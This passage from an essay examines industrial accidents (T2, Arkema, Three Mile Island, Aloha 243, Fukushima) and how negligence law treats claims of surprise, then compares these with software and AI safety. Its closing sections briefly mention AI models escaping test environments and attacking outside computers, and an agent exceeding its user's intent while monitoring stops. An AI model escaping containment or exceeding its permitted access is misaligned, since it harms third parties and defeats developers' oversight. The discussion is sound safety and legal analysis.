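Three of the first ten full-scale batches got hotter than expected. After Batch 1, in January 2004, T2 added cooling to the first step of the process. Batch 5 became a runaway reaction, in which the mixture produces heat faster than it loses it and the rising temperature speeds up the reaction further. Batch 10 also overheated, though less badly. These batches were precursors, smaller events that showed the same hazard before the serious accident. T2 adjusted the recipe each time and never repeated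 one to isolate the problem. After Batch 11, it told its investors that production had started successfully. From Batch 42, it made batches a third larger, and the CSB found no record that anyone had analysed the change.

The explosion happened during Batch 175. In the first step, operators melted sodium metal in a mixture of another ingredient and a solvent called diglyme. They turned the heating off at about 300°F (149°C), let the reaction heat itself, and started the cooling at about 360°F (182°C). This time the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 pm an employee phoned the owners to report a cooling problem. The chemical engineer came back, told a worker he thought there would be a fire, and motioned people to get away. He returned to the control room and died there when the reactor burst at 1:33 pm.

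The CSB concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. It then tested T2's recipe in small sealed containers, using equipment that any company could buy. The intended reaction took place at about 350°F. Above 390°F (199°C), a second, much more violent reaction began between the sodium and the solvent. The temperature rose at up to 2,340°F per minute, and the containers burst. T2 normally ran this step only about 40°F below the temperature at which the second reaction began. The chemist's experiments had never gone above 380°F, which was about 10°F too low to trigger it.

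The investigators' tests gave much milder results in open containers than in closed ones, because evaporating liquid carried heat away. A company that ran one open test could have underestimated the danger, though it might still have seen signs of a second reaction. T2's reactor had a rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts to release pressure, which the company had sized for normal operation. The disk was set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch. One set to burst at 75 would probably have released the pressure before the second reaction started.

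### A hazard study of T2's cooling system

One of T2's design consultants had advised it to carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a common form of process hazard analysis. The CSB found no evidence that T2 ever did.

In a HAZOP, a team takes one part of a plant at a time and states what it is supposed to do. The team then applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to imagine how it might do something else. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next, and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. At T2, water from the city supply was supposed to flow into a jacket around the reactor, boil, and leave as steam. A team studying the pipe that supplied this water might have written:

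| Guide word | Deviation | Possible causes | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No water reaches the jacket | Supply valve stuck shut; blocked pipe | The batch overheats | Test the recipe without cooling; add a second water supply |
| Less | Too little water reaches the jacket | Mineral scale; valve only partly open | The batch overheats more slowly | Inspect and clean the pipe regularly |
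| More | Too much water reaches the jacket | Valve stuck open; faulty thermometer | The reaction may stall and leave unreacted sodium | Work out how to restart safely |
| Reverse | Water runs out through the pipe that should fill the jacket | Drain valve stuck open | The jacket empties and the batch overheats | Give the drain its own connection |

The deviation in the "reverse" row was a real possibility because the supply and the drain shared one connection at the bottom of the jacket. The drain valve had already failed at least once, and T2 did no preventive maintenance on the cooling system.

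A team could have filled in this table without knowing about the second reaction. They would only have had to ask what would happen if the cooling stopped, and notice that they didn't know. The method is therefore useful against unknown hazards, but it can still fail. A team that assumed the rupture disk would relieve the pressure could have written "safeguards adequate" and moved on.

T2's record of 174 batches without an explosion was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If every batch had a 1.7% chance of exploding, 174 safe batches in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.983^174 ≈ 0.05. At T2's final rate of three batches a week, that risk would mean two or three explosions a year. Most of the successful batches also had working cooling, so they did not test what would happen without it.

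The engineer's return to the control room suggests that the size of the explosion surprised him. Honest ignorance was no defence for Menlove, so the best argument for the owners is that many chemical engineers might have been equally ignorant. In a 2006 survey of 180 American university departments of chemical engineering, only 11% required a course in process safety. The only published information the CSB found on the specific reactivity hazards of making MCMT was a 1960 patent, which suggested that sodium and diglyme react slightly above T2's operating temperature.

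Still, the general danger of runaway reactions and the ways to test for it were well documented. A consultant had recommended the right kind of study, and the process had already run away once, so the accident appears to have been foreseeable.

Even so, T2 does not seem to have broken the process safety rule in the step where the explosion happened. The rule applies to listed chemicals and to large quantities of flammable liquids and gases. T2 used no listed chemicals, and when OSHA tested the mixture from the first step, it did not meet the definition of a flammable liquid.

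### The 2002 study of reactive accidents

The CSB had described this gap in the rule five years before the explosion. For its 2002 study, it searched more than 40 data sources for serious accidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions in the United States. It found 167 between January 1980 and June 2001, and 48 of them killed a total of 108 people. It then checked whether the chemicals involved came under OSHA's rule or under a similar rule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 1996 to protect the public:

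| Were the chemicals covered? | OSHA's rule | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 20% |
| No | 50% | 60% |
| Could not tell | 20% | 20% |

Coverage was poor because both agencies relied on lists. OSHA took its reactive chemicals from a 1975 list that the National Fire Protection Association had compiled for emergency crews. The list rates how unstable each substance is by itself, but many accidents happen when two substances mix. At a Michigan leather company in 1999, a night supervisor assumed that a delivery was the chemical that usually came on that shift, and told the driver to unload it into the usual tank. Neither the delivered chemical nor the one in the tank was on OSHA's list, but together they produced a toxic gas that killed the driver.

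After an explosion killed five workers in New Jersey in 1995, six labour unions asked OSHA to extend the rule. Two industry associations replied that this would be expensive, especially for small businesses, and achieve little. The unions' proposal to add more of the fire association's chemicals would have had a limited effect. The CSB calculated that it would have covered fewer than half of the chemicals in the 167 accidents, and recommended covering combinations of chemicals and the conditions of each process instead. When the CSB reported on T2 in 2009, neither OSHA nor the EPA had fully done so.

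The study's best-known finding is that over 90% of the accidents involved hazards already documented in publicly available literature. This suggests that companies are seldom the first to encounter a chemical hazard, and that many could learn about it by reading. The CSB found that some companies made little use of the available tools. Five of the nine it surveyed considered computer programs for predicting reactions "not valuable".

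OSHA's *CSB Study & Report* (2004) goes further and says that the information needed to prevent the accident was public in over 90% of cases. The CSB study does not support this. A company may know that a substance can explode without knowing what amount or temperature is dangerous. Concept Sciences, a Pennsylvania company, knew that hydroxylamine was hazardous but did not evaluate the danger properly. Researchers have shown that hydroxylamine can explode at a concentration of about 85%. The last reading from the company's tank before it exploded in 1999 was 86%.

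Finding a warning in the literature is also much easier after an accident, when one knows which chemical to look up. The 90% figure is a little puzzling, because in the same study the CSB could not identify the type of hazard in 19% of the accidents. It may have judged by the chemicals involved, which it could often name even when it did not know what had gone wrong.

Information about causes was available for only 37 of the 167 accidents. Of those, one involved a previously unknown hazard, 16 involved inadequate evaluation of hazards, and nine involved inadequate identification. These may have been the most thoroughly investigated accidents, so they may not be typical. The CSB warns that its data are only a sample and cannot show how often such accidents happen or whether they are becoming more common. The sample also leaves out companies that searched for hazards and avoided an accident,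 so it cannot be used to calculate how well searching works. But it is a good reason to require a company that blames an accident on an unknown reaction to show what it read and tested.

### Duties that do not depend on a list

American law has two broader duties that partly fill the gap. One, the general duty in the 1970 workplace safety law, requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury. To enforce it, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard, so the duty is little help when a whole industry has failed to look for hazards.

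The Clean Air Act has had its own general duty since 1990, and this one requires companies that handle extremely hazardous substances to identify hazards "using appropriate hazard assessment techniques". They must also design and maintain a safe facility and limit the harm from any release. The duty can apply to substances that are not on the EPA's accident-prevention list. It seems to have applied to T2, since the EPA classes MCMT as extremely hazardous. But the duty does little to prevent accidents unless the EPA enforces it before they happen. According to the CSB, by 2002 the EPA had used its power to issue orders under this duty only once for a reactive hazard.

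British employers have to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The software company in the earlier example could refuse a $60,000 review under Hand's formula, because the expected loss was only $50,000. It probably couldn't refuse under the British test, because the review costs only slightly more than the expected loss. The law sets no fixed ratio, so the result for a $200,000 review is harder to predict.

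The burden of proof also differs. A British employer on trial for breaking this duty has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, whereas in an American negligence case the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was negligent. If nobody knows how large the risk was, that uncertainty tends to count against the employer in Britain and against the injured person in the United States.

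### Arkema and the flood

Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas, made organic peroxides, which manufacturers use to produce plastics. These chemicals break down and can catch fire if they get too warm, so Arkema kept some in refrigerated warehouses. CSB's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018) explains that Arkema, unlike T2, understood the reaction and had analysed what would happen if the refrigeration failed. It had spare refrigeration systems, emergency generators, liquid nitrogen and refrigerated trailers.

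In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey flooded the plant and defeated all of these safeguards. On Sunday 27 August, as the water rose, workers began moving the peroxides from the warehouses into trailers. At about 2 am on Monday the water reached the main transformers, and the workers soon had to turn off the generators as well. They got six trailers to high ground, but the water trapped three others. Emergency crews evacuated the workers on Tuesday. The three trapped trailers burned on Thursday and Friday, and the authorities then burned the other six so that residents could go home. Twenty-one people sought medical attention, and more than 200 residents stayed away for a week.

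Several safeguards give much less protection if one event can disable them all. Suppose each of Arkema's four safeguards had a one in ten chance of failing when needed. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. But if a single flood can disable all four, the chance of losing them all is at least the chance of that flood. A "500-year" flood has a 0.2% chance of happening in any year, or about 6% over 30 years.

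Arkema called the flooding unprecedented, and Good Morning America quoted its statement that the CSB's report showed the "unforeseeable nature" of what it had faced. There is a good case for this. The water rose above the 500-year level, and the plant appears to have had enough protection against a 100-year flood. The CSB also found that industry guidance at the time was either too general or not cautious enough. For example, one engineering standard would have required Arkema to raise the equipment in a new building to 54 feet above sea level, and Harvey's floodwater rose higher than that.

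But Arkema had not looked carefully at the flood risk. A government map had placed the whole site in a floodplain since 2007, and the company's insurer pointed out the danger in 2016. Apart from a former manager, employees at the plant seemed not to know this. The team that analysed the hazards of the refrigerated warehouses documented no flood risk. Long-serving employees remembered at most two feet of water and thought a 2001 storm had been the worst, although records suggest that storms in 1994 and 2015 caused more flooding at the site. The nearest water gauge had recorded three 100-year floods since 1994. The CSB's lead investigator, Mark Wingard, said companies should not rely on personal experience to judge such risks (ICIS, *US Chem Safety Board report cites lack of industry guidance*, 2018).

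Arkema therefore seems not to have searched properly, but it is less clear that a proper search would have prevented the fires. Even if it had studied the flood maps and followed the usual guidance, the water would probably have reached its equipment. But the six trailers on high ground did not catch fire until the authorities burned them, and the CSB thinks their refrigeration was probably still working. Moving all of the peroxides to high ground before the storm might have been a fairly cheap precaution. Arkema would have had to do this early, because almost nothing could be done once the rain started, as Wingard told Insurance Journal (*Harvey-Arkema Lesson*, 2018).

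Texas prosecutors charged Arkema, its chief executive and the former plant manager with recklessly releasing an air contaminant. They argued that the company should have moved the peroxides before the predicted flooding. Arkema's lawyers called the hurricane an act of God that no one could have anticipated, according to KHOU. CBS News' *Judge Tosses Case Over Texas Chemical Plant Fire During Harvey* reports that the judge ended what remained of the case on 1 October 2020, without letting the jury decide, because the prosecutors had not presented enough evidence. She had also sanctioned them for withholding evidence from the defence.

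The acquittals do not prove that the flood was unforeseeable or that Arkema took reasonable care. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and people who did not know about the flood maps could hardly have consciously ignored them. Their ignorance would be a much weaker defence to a negligence claim, where what they should have known also counts. Anyone suing for damages would have to prove the facts without the CSB's conclusions, which federal law bars as evidence in such cases.

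### Changes to the rules since 2024

The EPA revised its accident rule in 2024, emphasising among other things that companies must evaluate natural hazards and any power loss they might cause, which was the problem at Crosby. In February 2026, under a new administration, the EPA proposed changing many of the 2024 provisions, including those on natural hazards and power loss (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026).

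The EPA tightened its Risk Management Program rule in 2017, loosened it in 2019 and tightened it again in 2024, and each version led to lawsuits, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). In August 2026, Spencer Fane expected the EPA to finalize its latest proposed revisions later that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). OSHA's process safety rule was still in force that month.

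Even if the EPA removes the specific wording on floods and power cuts, the general duty in the Clean Air Act will remain, because only Congress can repeal it. A company in a floodplain would still have to identify its hazards by appropriate methods. But the company could more easily argue that it had not been told to include weather hazards.

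## Aviation, nuclear power and the limits of the comparison

Complete surprises seem to be rare among the chemical accidents that the CSB studied. But the sociologists Charles Perrow and John Downer, who studied nuclear plants and aircraft, argue that some accidents will happen however careful everyone is. If they are right, some developers who say they could not have foreseen or prevented a failure are telling the truth, and a court that always blamed somebody would sometimes be wrong.

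### Small faults that combine

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains the theory Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Valves stick and fuses blow in every large plant. Engineers can't prevent all of these faults, so they install backups that make each one harmless. But in a system with enough parts, a few small faults will eventually coincide in a way that defeats the backups.

Suppose 1,000 different minor faults can occur in a nuclear plant, which gives about 166 million possible combinations of three. If one in a hundred of these combinations would cause a disaster, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year, the plant will have a disaster about once every 600 years. A country with 100 such plants will have one about every six years. No engineer could sensibly guard against each combination, or know which one would occur.

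Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves controlling the flow of cold water. The backup valves were closed when they should have been open, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light showing this. Then a relief valve stuck, and its indicator light gave the wrong reading. Each fault was unremarkable by itself, but the operators could not work out what the reactor was doing in time to prevent a meltdown.

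Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents likely. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts of the system affect each other in ways operators do not expect or cannot see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that trouble spreads quickly and leaves little chance to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because the failure of its sociology department would not immediately affect the physicists. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. Nuclear plants and large aircraft are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not common, and he did not consider Bhopal or Chernobyl normal accidents.

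Three Mile Island may not have been a "normal accident" either. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argued that management failures readily explain it. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* describes an earlier, similar malfunction at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where an operator realised what was happening and prevented an accident. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, the company that ran Three Mile Island later filed a $4 billion claim against the US nuclear regulator for not passing on this warning. This counts against Perrow's theory, because if the accident had come from a one-in-a-billion coincidence, something so similar should not have happened at another plant shortly before.

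Engineers have also objected to Perrow's conclusion that we should not build some of these systems at all. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think he was too pessimistic because he considered only one safety measure, redundancy, or adding backups. They agree that backups make a system more complex and can cause accidents themselves. In 1966 a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink.

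The lifeboat argument matters for negligence because someone who builds a complex, tightly coupled system can foresee that small faults will sometimes combine badly, but not which ones. A reasonable builder would therefore take precautions that work whichever faults combine. If an accident happens despite them, the builder has a much better claim to have been unlucky rather than negligent.

### Well-founded beliefs that turn out to be false

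Downer describes another kind of unavoidable accident, which he calls epistemic, that happens when engineers rely on a well-founded belief that turns out to be false. His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its cabin roof on 28 April 1988 while flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the plane, and eight other people were seriously injured. The pilots managed to land.

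Boeing's engineers had believed a 737 could not fail in this way. They had divided its skin into ten-inch squares, bordered by reinforcing strips called tear straps. If the skin cracked, the straps were meant to redirect the crack so that a small flap would open and let the air out gently. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers also believed cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them before they became dangerous.

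Boeing had tested these beliefs. When its engineers cut into a pressurised section of fuselage with two 15-inch blades, the skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised and depressurised half a section 150,000 times, to simulate twice the plane's intended number of flights, and found no major cracks.

But the test fuselage was new, and Boeing had glued its panels together properly. On some early 737s the glue failed, and salt water crept between the panels and corroded them. The rivets then had to carry loads meant for the glue, and tiny cracks formed next to many of them. On flight 243, a row of these cracks suddenly joined into one too long for the tear straps to stop. To discover this by testing, Boeing might have had to fly badly glued planes through salty air for decades. Downer argues more generally that every test leaves something out, and that engineers decide what to leave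 out using the same theories they are testing.

The accident record makes the failure look less surprising. FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a history of the accident by the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, lists these earlier events:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | The first reports of corrosion in the joints between panels |
| 1972 | Boeing stopped using this type of joint in new planes |
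| 1974 | Reports that tear straps were coming unglued; Boeing advised airlines to check the joints for fatigue cracks |
| 1981 | Another 737-200 broke up over Taiwan because of corrosion in its lower fuselage |
| 1987 | After cracks had appeared in several joints on planes in service, the FAA ordered inspections of only two of the joints that Boeing had listed |

Boeing's list included the joint that failed in 1988, but the FAA's order did not cover it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, put most of the blame on the airline. According to the NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the probable cause was that Aloha's maintenance programme had failed to detect the damage. Aloha scheduled its major inspections by flight hours, although fuselage fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights. This plane had made 89,680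 flights, averaging 24 minutes each, while Boeing's test implies that the company had designed it for about 75,000. Investigators found bulging skin or popped rivets on almost all of Aloha's other 737s. A passenger had noticed a crack while boarding but did not mention it to the crew.

Downer replies that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that any airline's maintenance looks messy when investigators examine it closely. He also says that his argument does not depend on Aloha, because engineers have to rely on beliefs that might be false, so some accidents will result from false beliefs that were reasonable at the time. This seems right, but it would be a poor defence to a negligence claim over flight 243. Even if nobody knew that the cracks could join up so quickly, the industry knew that corroded and cracked joints were dangerous, and repairing them would have saved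 the flight attendant. Similar reasoning defeated the Post Office in *Hughes*.

The Comet, an early British jet airliner, is a better example. In January 1954 one broke up and fell into the sea, and investigators could not find out why. They did not recover enough wreckage to explain it until after another Comet was lost three months later. They then discovered that stress concentrated at the corners of the square windows had cracked the metal. The designers may well have had good reasons for trusting the windows, but the decision to fly the planes again before anyone had explained the January crash is harder to defend.

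Engineers therefore learn less from Perrow's normal accidents than from Downer's epistemic accidents. Normal accidents are expected as a class, and the investigators of a stuck valve learn nothing new about valves. An epistemic accident reveals a mistaken belief, and it is likely to happen again until engineers correct that belief. Epistemic accidents are also more likely in novel systems than in familiar ones. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) adds that a repeat of a known mistake would no longer be an epistemic accident. A developer can therefore use ignorance as an excuse only once for each false belief.

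### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the water reached about 14 metres. The flood destroyed the emergency generators and electrical equipment that the plant needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, concluded in 2012 that its employees "could not possibly have imagined" such an event.

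In spring 2008, three years before the Fukushima accident, a TEPCO calculation showed that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) describes how the company reached this figure, largely from evidence that became public during later trials. In 2002 a government earthquake body had warned that a magnitude-8 tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO had been using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that assumed no major earthquake of this kind would happen there. In 2006 the government revised its safety guide and asked power companies to check their plants again, and TEPCO's civil engineers decided to base their calculation on the 2002 assessment.

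The engineers began to study sea walls and breakwaters. But on 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to research the 2002 assessment, and to keep the old assumptions until the society had finished. One of the engineers, Makoto Takao, later testified that he "lost heart". His group manager saw the decision as buying time. A senior manager who had thought it unrealistic to prepare for a 15.7-metre tsunami admitted to prosecutors that there were no particular scientific grounds for rejecting the engineers' judgment.

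In 2009 the engineers proposed a team of people from the different groups in their department to plan countermeasures. A manager in another group replied that TEPCO could not expect equipment makers to design anything until it had settled on a water level. It couldn't settle on one because it was waiting for the research. By March 2011, TEPCO had taken no effective precautions.

Downer thinks Fukushima was at least partly an epistemic accident, because its designers relied on the best seismology available at the time. He concedes that this claim is weaker if we expect operators to rebuild plants as the science changes. It seems reasonable to expect at least some response, since TEPCO's own engineers had redone the calculation. As in *Roe*, a belief that was reasonable at one date can become careless later, so the designers may have an excellent excuse that the managers of 2008 do not share.

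The Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, set up by Japan's parliament, called the Fukushima disaster "manmade" and its direct causes "all foreseeable". It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It also thought TEPCO was trying to avoid responsibility by blaming everything on the unexpected tsunami and denying that the earthquake had done any damage.

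### How the courts reached opposite conclusions

Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a citizens' panel forced a trial. Court-appointed lawyers then accused three executives of professional negligence, citing, among other things, the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019. CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, an account by an anti-nuclear group, reports that the court doubted that the 2002 assessment was "objectively reliable". The Japan Times (2025) reported that Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two surviving defendants in March 2025, agreeing that the accident was unpredictable.

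Meanwhile TEPCO's shareholders had sued former executives on the company's behalf. In 2022 the same district court ruled for the shareholders, finding that the 2002 assessment was scientifically reliable and that the managers should have acted on it. It ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen ($97 billion, according to Fortune, 2022). The Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling in June 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the presiding judge thought TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not a sufficient basis for rapid construction work. The judge called the tsunami "not foreseeable". The shareholders' lawyer said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

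The courts disagreed about how strong a warning must be before a company has to act on it, more than about what TEPCO had known. According to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, the district court treated the assessment as a credible warning, while the High Court treated it as one opinion among many. The criminal standard of proof may help explain the acquittals, but it cannot explain why the two courts disagreed in the shareholders' case, which was civil.

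Part of the explanation may be that the judges had different precautions in mind. Todaii News reports that the High Court did not think the assessment created a legal duty to shut down the plant while TEPCO built tsunami defences. That view is plausible for such an expensive precaution, but the shareholders had also suggested cheaper ones, such as putting an emergency power source on higher ground (Taipei Times, 2025).

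Learned Hand's formula shows why the choice of precaution matters. Suppose that in 2008 the assessment had a one in ten chance of being right, and that if it was right, there was a 1% chance of such a tsunami during the rest of the plant's life. The overall probability would be 0.1%, and with a loss of 13.3 trillion yen, P × L would be 13.3 billion yen, or almost $100 million. That might not justify closing the plant, but it would pay for a lot of waterproofing and some generators on higher ground. Doubts about a warning reduce the amount a company should spend on precautions, but usually not to zero.

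Muto reasonably asked for more research, but he could have ordered some cheap precautions in the meantime, and the district court's argument on this point seems stronger. The former executives also argued that no measures would have prevented the accident. That is a serious defence, but it concerns causation, not whether the tsunami was foreseeable.

Goto (2024), in *ESG, Externalities, and the Limits of the Business Judgment Rule*, warns that personal liability on the scale of the 2022 award, which directors' insurance does not cover, could discourage directors from taking risks that benefit society. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*, by contrast, quotes the shareholders' lawyer as calling the reversal "logically flawed", because scientists still cannot predict earthquakes and tsunamis, so by the court's reasoning nobody could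 ever be liable. He overstates the point, since a stronger scientific consensus might have satisfied the High Court, but a company that waits for consensus may act too late to prevent an accident.

### Differences between software and industrial plants

A few people in computer security now compare AI failures with industrial accidents. Mogull (2026), in *Downwind of the Labs*, argues that governments regulate chemical plants because poisonous gas drifts over people who have no dealings with the company. He thinks the same reasoning applies when an AI model escapes from a test and attacks a stranger's computers. CrowdStrike's customers, by contrast, had chosen to install its software. Mogull believes these escapes are the first significant accidents in computing to directly harm an organisation with no relationship to the company responsible. Morris's worm similarly harmed universities in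 1988, although Morris was a student and not a company.

The comparison is limited because nobody can look up what a new AI model will do, the way a chemist can look up the properties of most common substances. This difference is real but smaller than it seems, since almost nothing had been published about the hazards of T2's recipe either until the CSB tested it. If the information doesn't exist, the company has a reason to produce it.

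A chemist can learn more from a test than a model's developer can, however. A reaction that runs away in one sealed container will probably do so in the next, whereas a model may behave well under one set of instructions and badly under another. Downer's 2019 paper describes a similar problem with a genetically modified bacterium. Regulators' usual tests used sterile soil, and the danger appeared only when researchers at an Oregon university grew wheat in living soil containing the bacterium and the wheat died. Other scientists disputed how close the bacterium had come to release. Still, the example suggests that a developer who has tested a model only in artificial conditions should not be too confident about how it will behave elsewhere.

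Computer security also differs from chemical safety because attackers search for the one input that nobody tested. Past performance is therefore poor evidence about future attacks, as the FFmpeg flaw showed. But the nuclear industry has adaptive enemies too. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, American regulators told nuclear plants to prepare ways of cooling their fuel even if an explosion or fire had destroyed large parts of the site. The Japanese commission thought that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted these measures. They had to work without anyone knowing in advance how the damage would happen, so they would have helped against a tsunami as well.

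The speed of software changes is harder to reconcile with the older rules. Downer attributes the safety of modern airliners largely to experience. Engineers have learned from tens of millions of flights and kept the basic design similar enough for old lessons to remain useful. Software companies may release a new version every week, and an AI company may replace a model before anyone has learned much about it. An analysis updated every five years, as OSHA's process safety rule allows, would be nearly useless for such products. But companies can automate much of the checking and save the slower reviews for changes that matter, such as giving an agent access to the internet. OSHA already makes a similar distinction by exempting the replacement of a part with an equivalent one. A company that changes its product too often to check it has chosen that pace and could slow down.

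Because software is copied, one fault can cause failures on many computers at once, which is rare in industrial accidents. Aircraft of the same model may share a defect, but they age at different rates, so owners can learn from the first failure before the others occur. CrowdStrike's update crashed about 8.5 million computers at almost the same time. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of crashing a computer. If every computer failed independently, about 85,000 out of 8.5 million would crash. If they all share the same fault, there is a 1% chance that all 8.5 million crash. The expected number of crashes is the same, but hospitals and airlines can cope much better with scattered failures. In Perrow's terms, sending an update to everyone at once is tight coupling. Few chemical companies can reduce the size of an accident as easily as software developers can loosen this coupling. If developers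 first send the update to one computer in a thousand and wait for the result, they limit the damage to 8,500 computers.

Software companies have less excuse for skipping tests than aircraft makers do, though they might cite their ability to test a program thoroughly and withdraw it if something goes wrong as a reason to avoid heavy safety rules. Boeing could not have flown a hundred 737s around Hawaii for twenty years before selling any, but a software company can run thousands of copies of a program overnight. Under Hand's formula, skipping a test is harder to justify when the test costs little. Withdrawing a program does not restart a computer that has already crashed or recover stolen data. It protects the people whom the fault has not yet reached, so it works best when a company releases its product in stages.

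Finally, most software failures don't injure anyone. A photo app that might lose some pictures doesn't need a chlorine plant's paperwork, and requiring it would mainly hurt small developers. This is the best objection to copying industrial safety law wholesale, but it applies only to rules that treat all software alike, and it doesn't excuse the maker of a hospital's drug pump. Financial losses also count in Hand's formula, even if the economic loss rule often prevents victims from recovering them. The amount of care should depend on which systems and data the software can reach and how much damage it could do to them.

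### Which duties carry over

The duty to search for hazards carries over well because it does not require anyone to know the hazard in advance. A team studying an AI agent could ask the kind of questions a HAZOP team asks about a pipe, such as what happens if the agent does more than its user intended or if the monitoring stops. The team could notice that nothing limits the agent's access without predicting how either failure might happen.

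A written record matters at least as much in software as in chemistry. TEPCO's internal documents and emails helped investigators find out who had known about the 15.7-metre estimate. A developer's test records can likewise show whether a failure surprised the whole company or only the managers who had not listened to their engineers. Some companies may therefore prefer to write less down, so voluntary record-keeping would probably not be enough.

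The duty to manage change also carries over if reviews keep pace with the product. The duty to investigate precursors does too, and it may be the most valuable of these duties, since a warning about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Under a duty like OSHA's, an AI developer would have to investigate a model's failed attempt to leave its test environment, even if the attempt did no harm. Other developers would also need to hear about it, since they may be building similar models.

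Chemical safety's quantity thresholds do not carry over to software. OSHA's rule applies to a listed chemical only when a company has more than a certain weight of it, because ten tonnes of a poisonous gas can do more harm than ten grams. A program can be copied a million times within minutes, and a small program in a power station may be more dangerous than a large one in a toy. Regulators could base a threshold for AI models on the computing power used to train them, but that is a poor guide to where people will use a model or what access they will give it.

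Fixed failure rates are also misleading for software. An engineer who knows from long records that a type of valve sticks once in 10,000 uses can estimate how often a plant will need its backup. A software flaw may cause no trouble in a billion ordinary uses, then cause a failure every time an attacker enters the right input. Even without an attacker, a rate measured on last month's version may not apply to this month's. A developer can still use test results to compare two versions or find weaknesses, but should not multiply the measured failure rates together to predict one accident in 10,000 years.

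## Whether a claim of surprise is evidence of negligence

A developer that searched for hazards and kept records of the search has something to show a court after an accident. One that can only say it was surprised has much less, and critics often treat the statement itself as a sign of fault. They reason roughly like this:

1. A careful developer would have looked for this kind of failure.
2. Looking would have revealed it.
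3. The developer was surprised.
4. So the developer did not look, or ignored the result.

If the first two premises always held, the conclusion would nearly follow, because a careful developer would have found the danger and could not have been surprised by it. But the words "or ignored the result" only make sense for a company whose members knew different things, because a single developer who found the danger and ignored it should not have been surprised either. For example, TEPCO called the tsunami unimaginable although its own engineers had calculated a wave of roughly that height three years earlier.

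### Testing the premises

Nobody can look for everything, so whether a careful developer would have looked for a failure depends on what kind of failure it is. The premise that a careful developer would have looked has a legal counterpart in constructive knowledge, which treats defendants as knowing what a competent person in their role would have found out. The premise is easiest to defend if competitors test for the problem or a similar incident has already happened. It is weakest for a whole new class of failure, as format string flaws once were.

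A court can often examine this premise without asking whether anyone was surprised. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been using ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly before and after release. Test schedules and emails should show which account is right.

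The premise that looking would have revealed the failure is less certain, because searches miss things. If a good set of tests has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw, the flaw will still surprise 40 of every 100 careful developers who have it in their code and run the tests. People had fuzzed and reviewed FFmpeg's code for 16 years without noticing its flaw.

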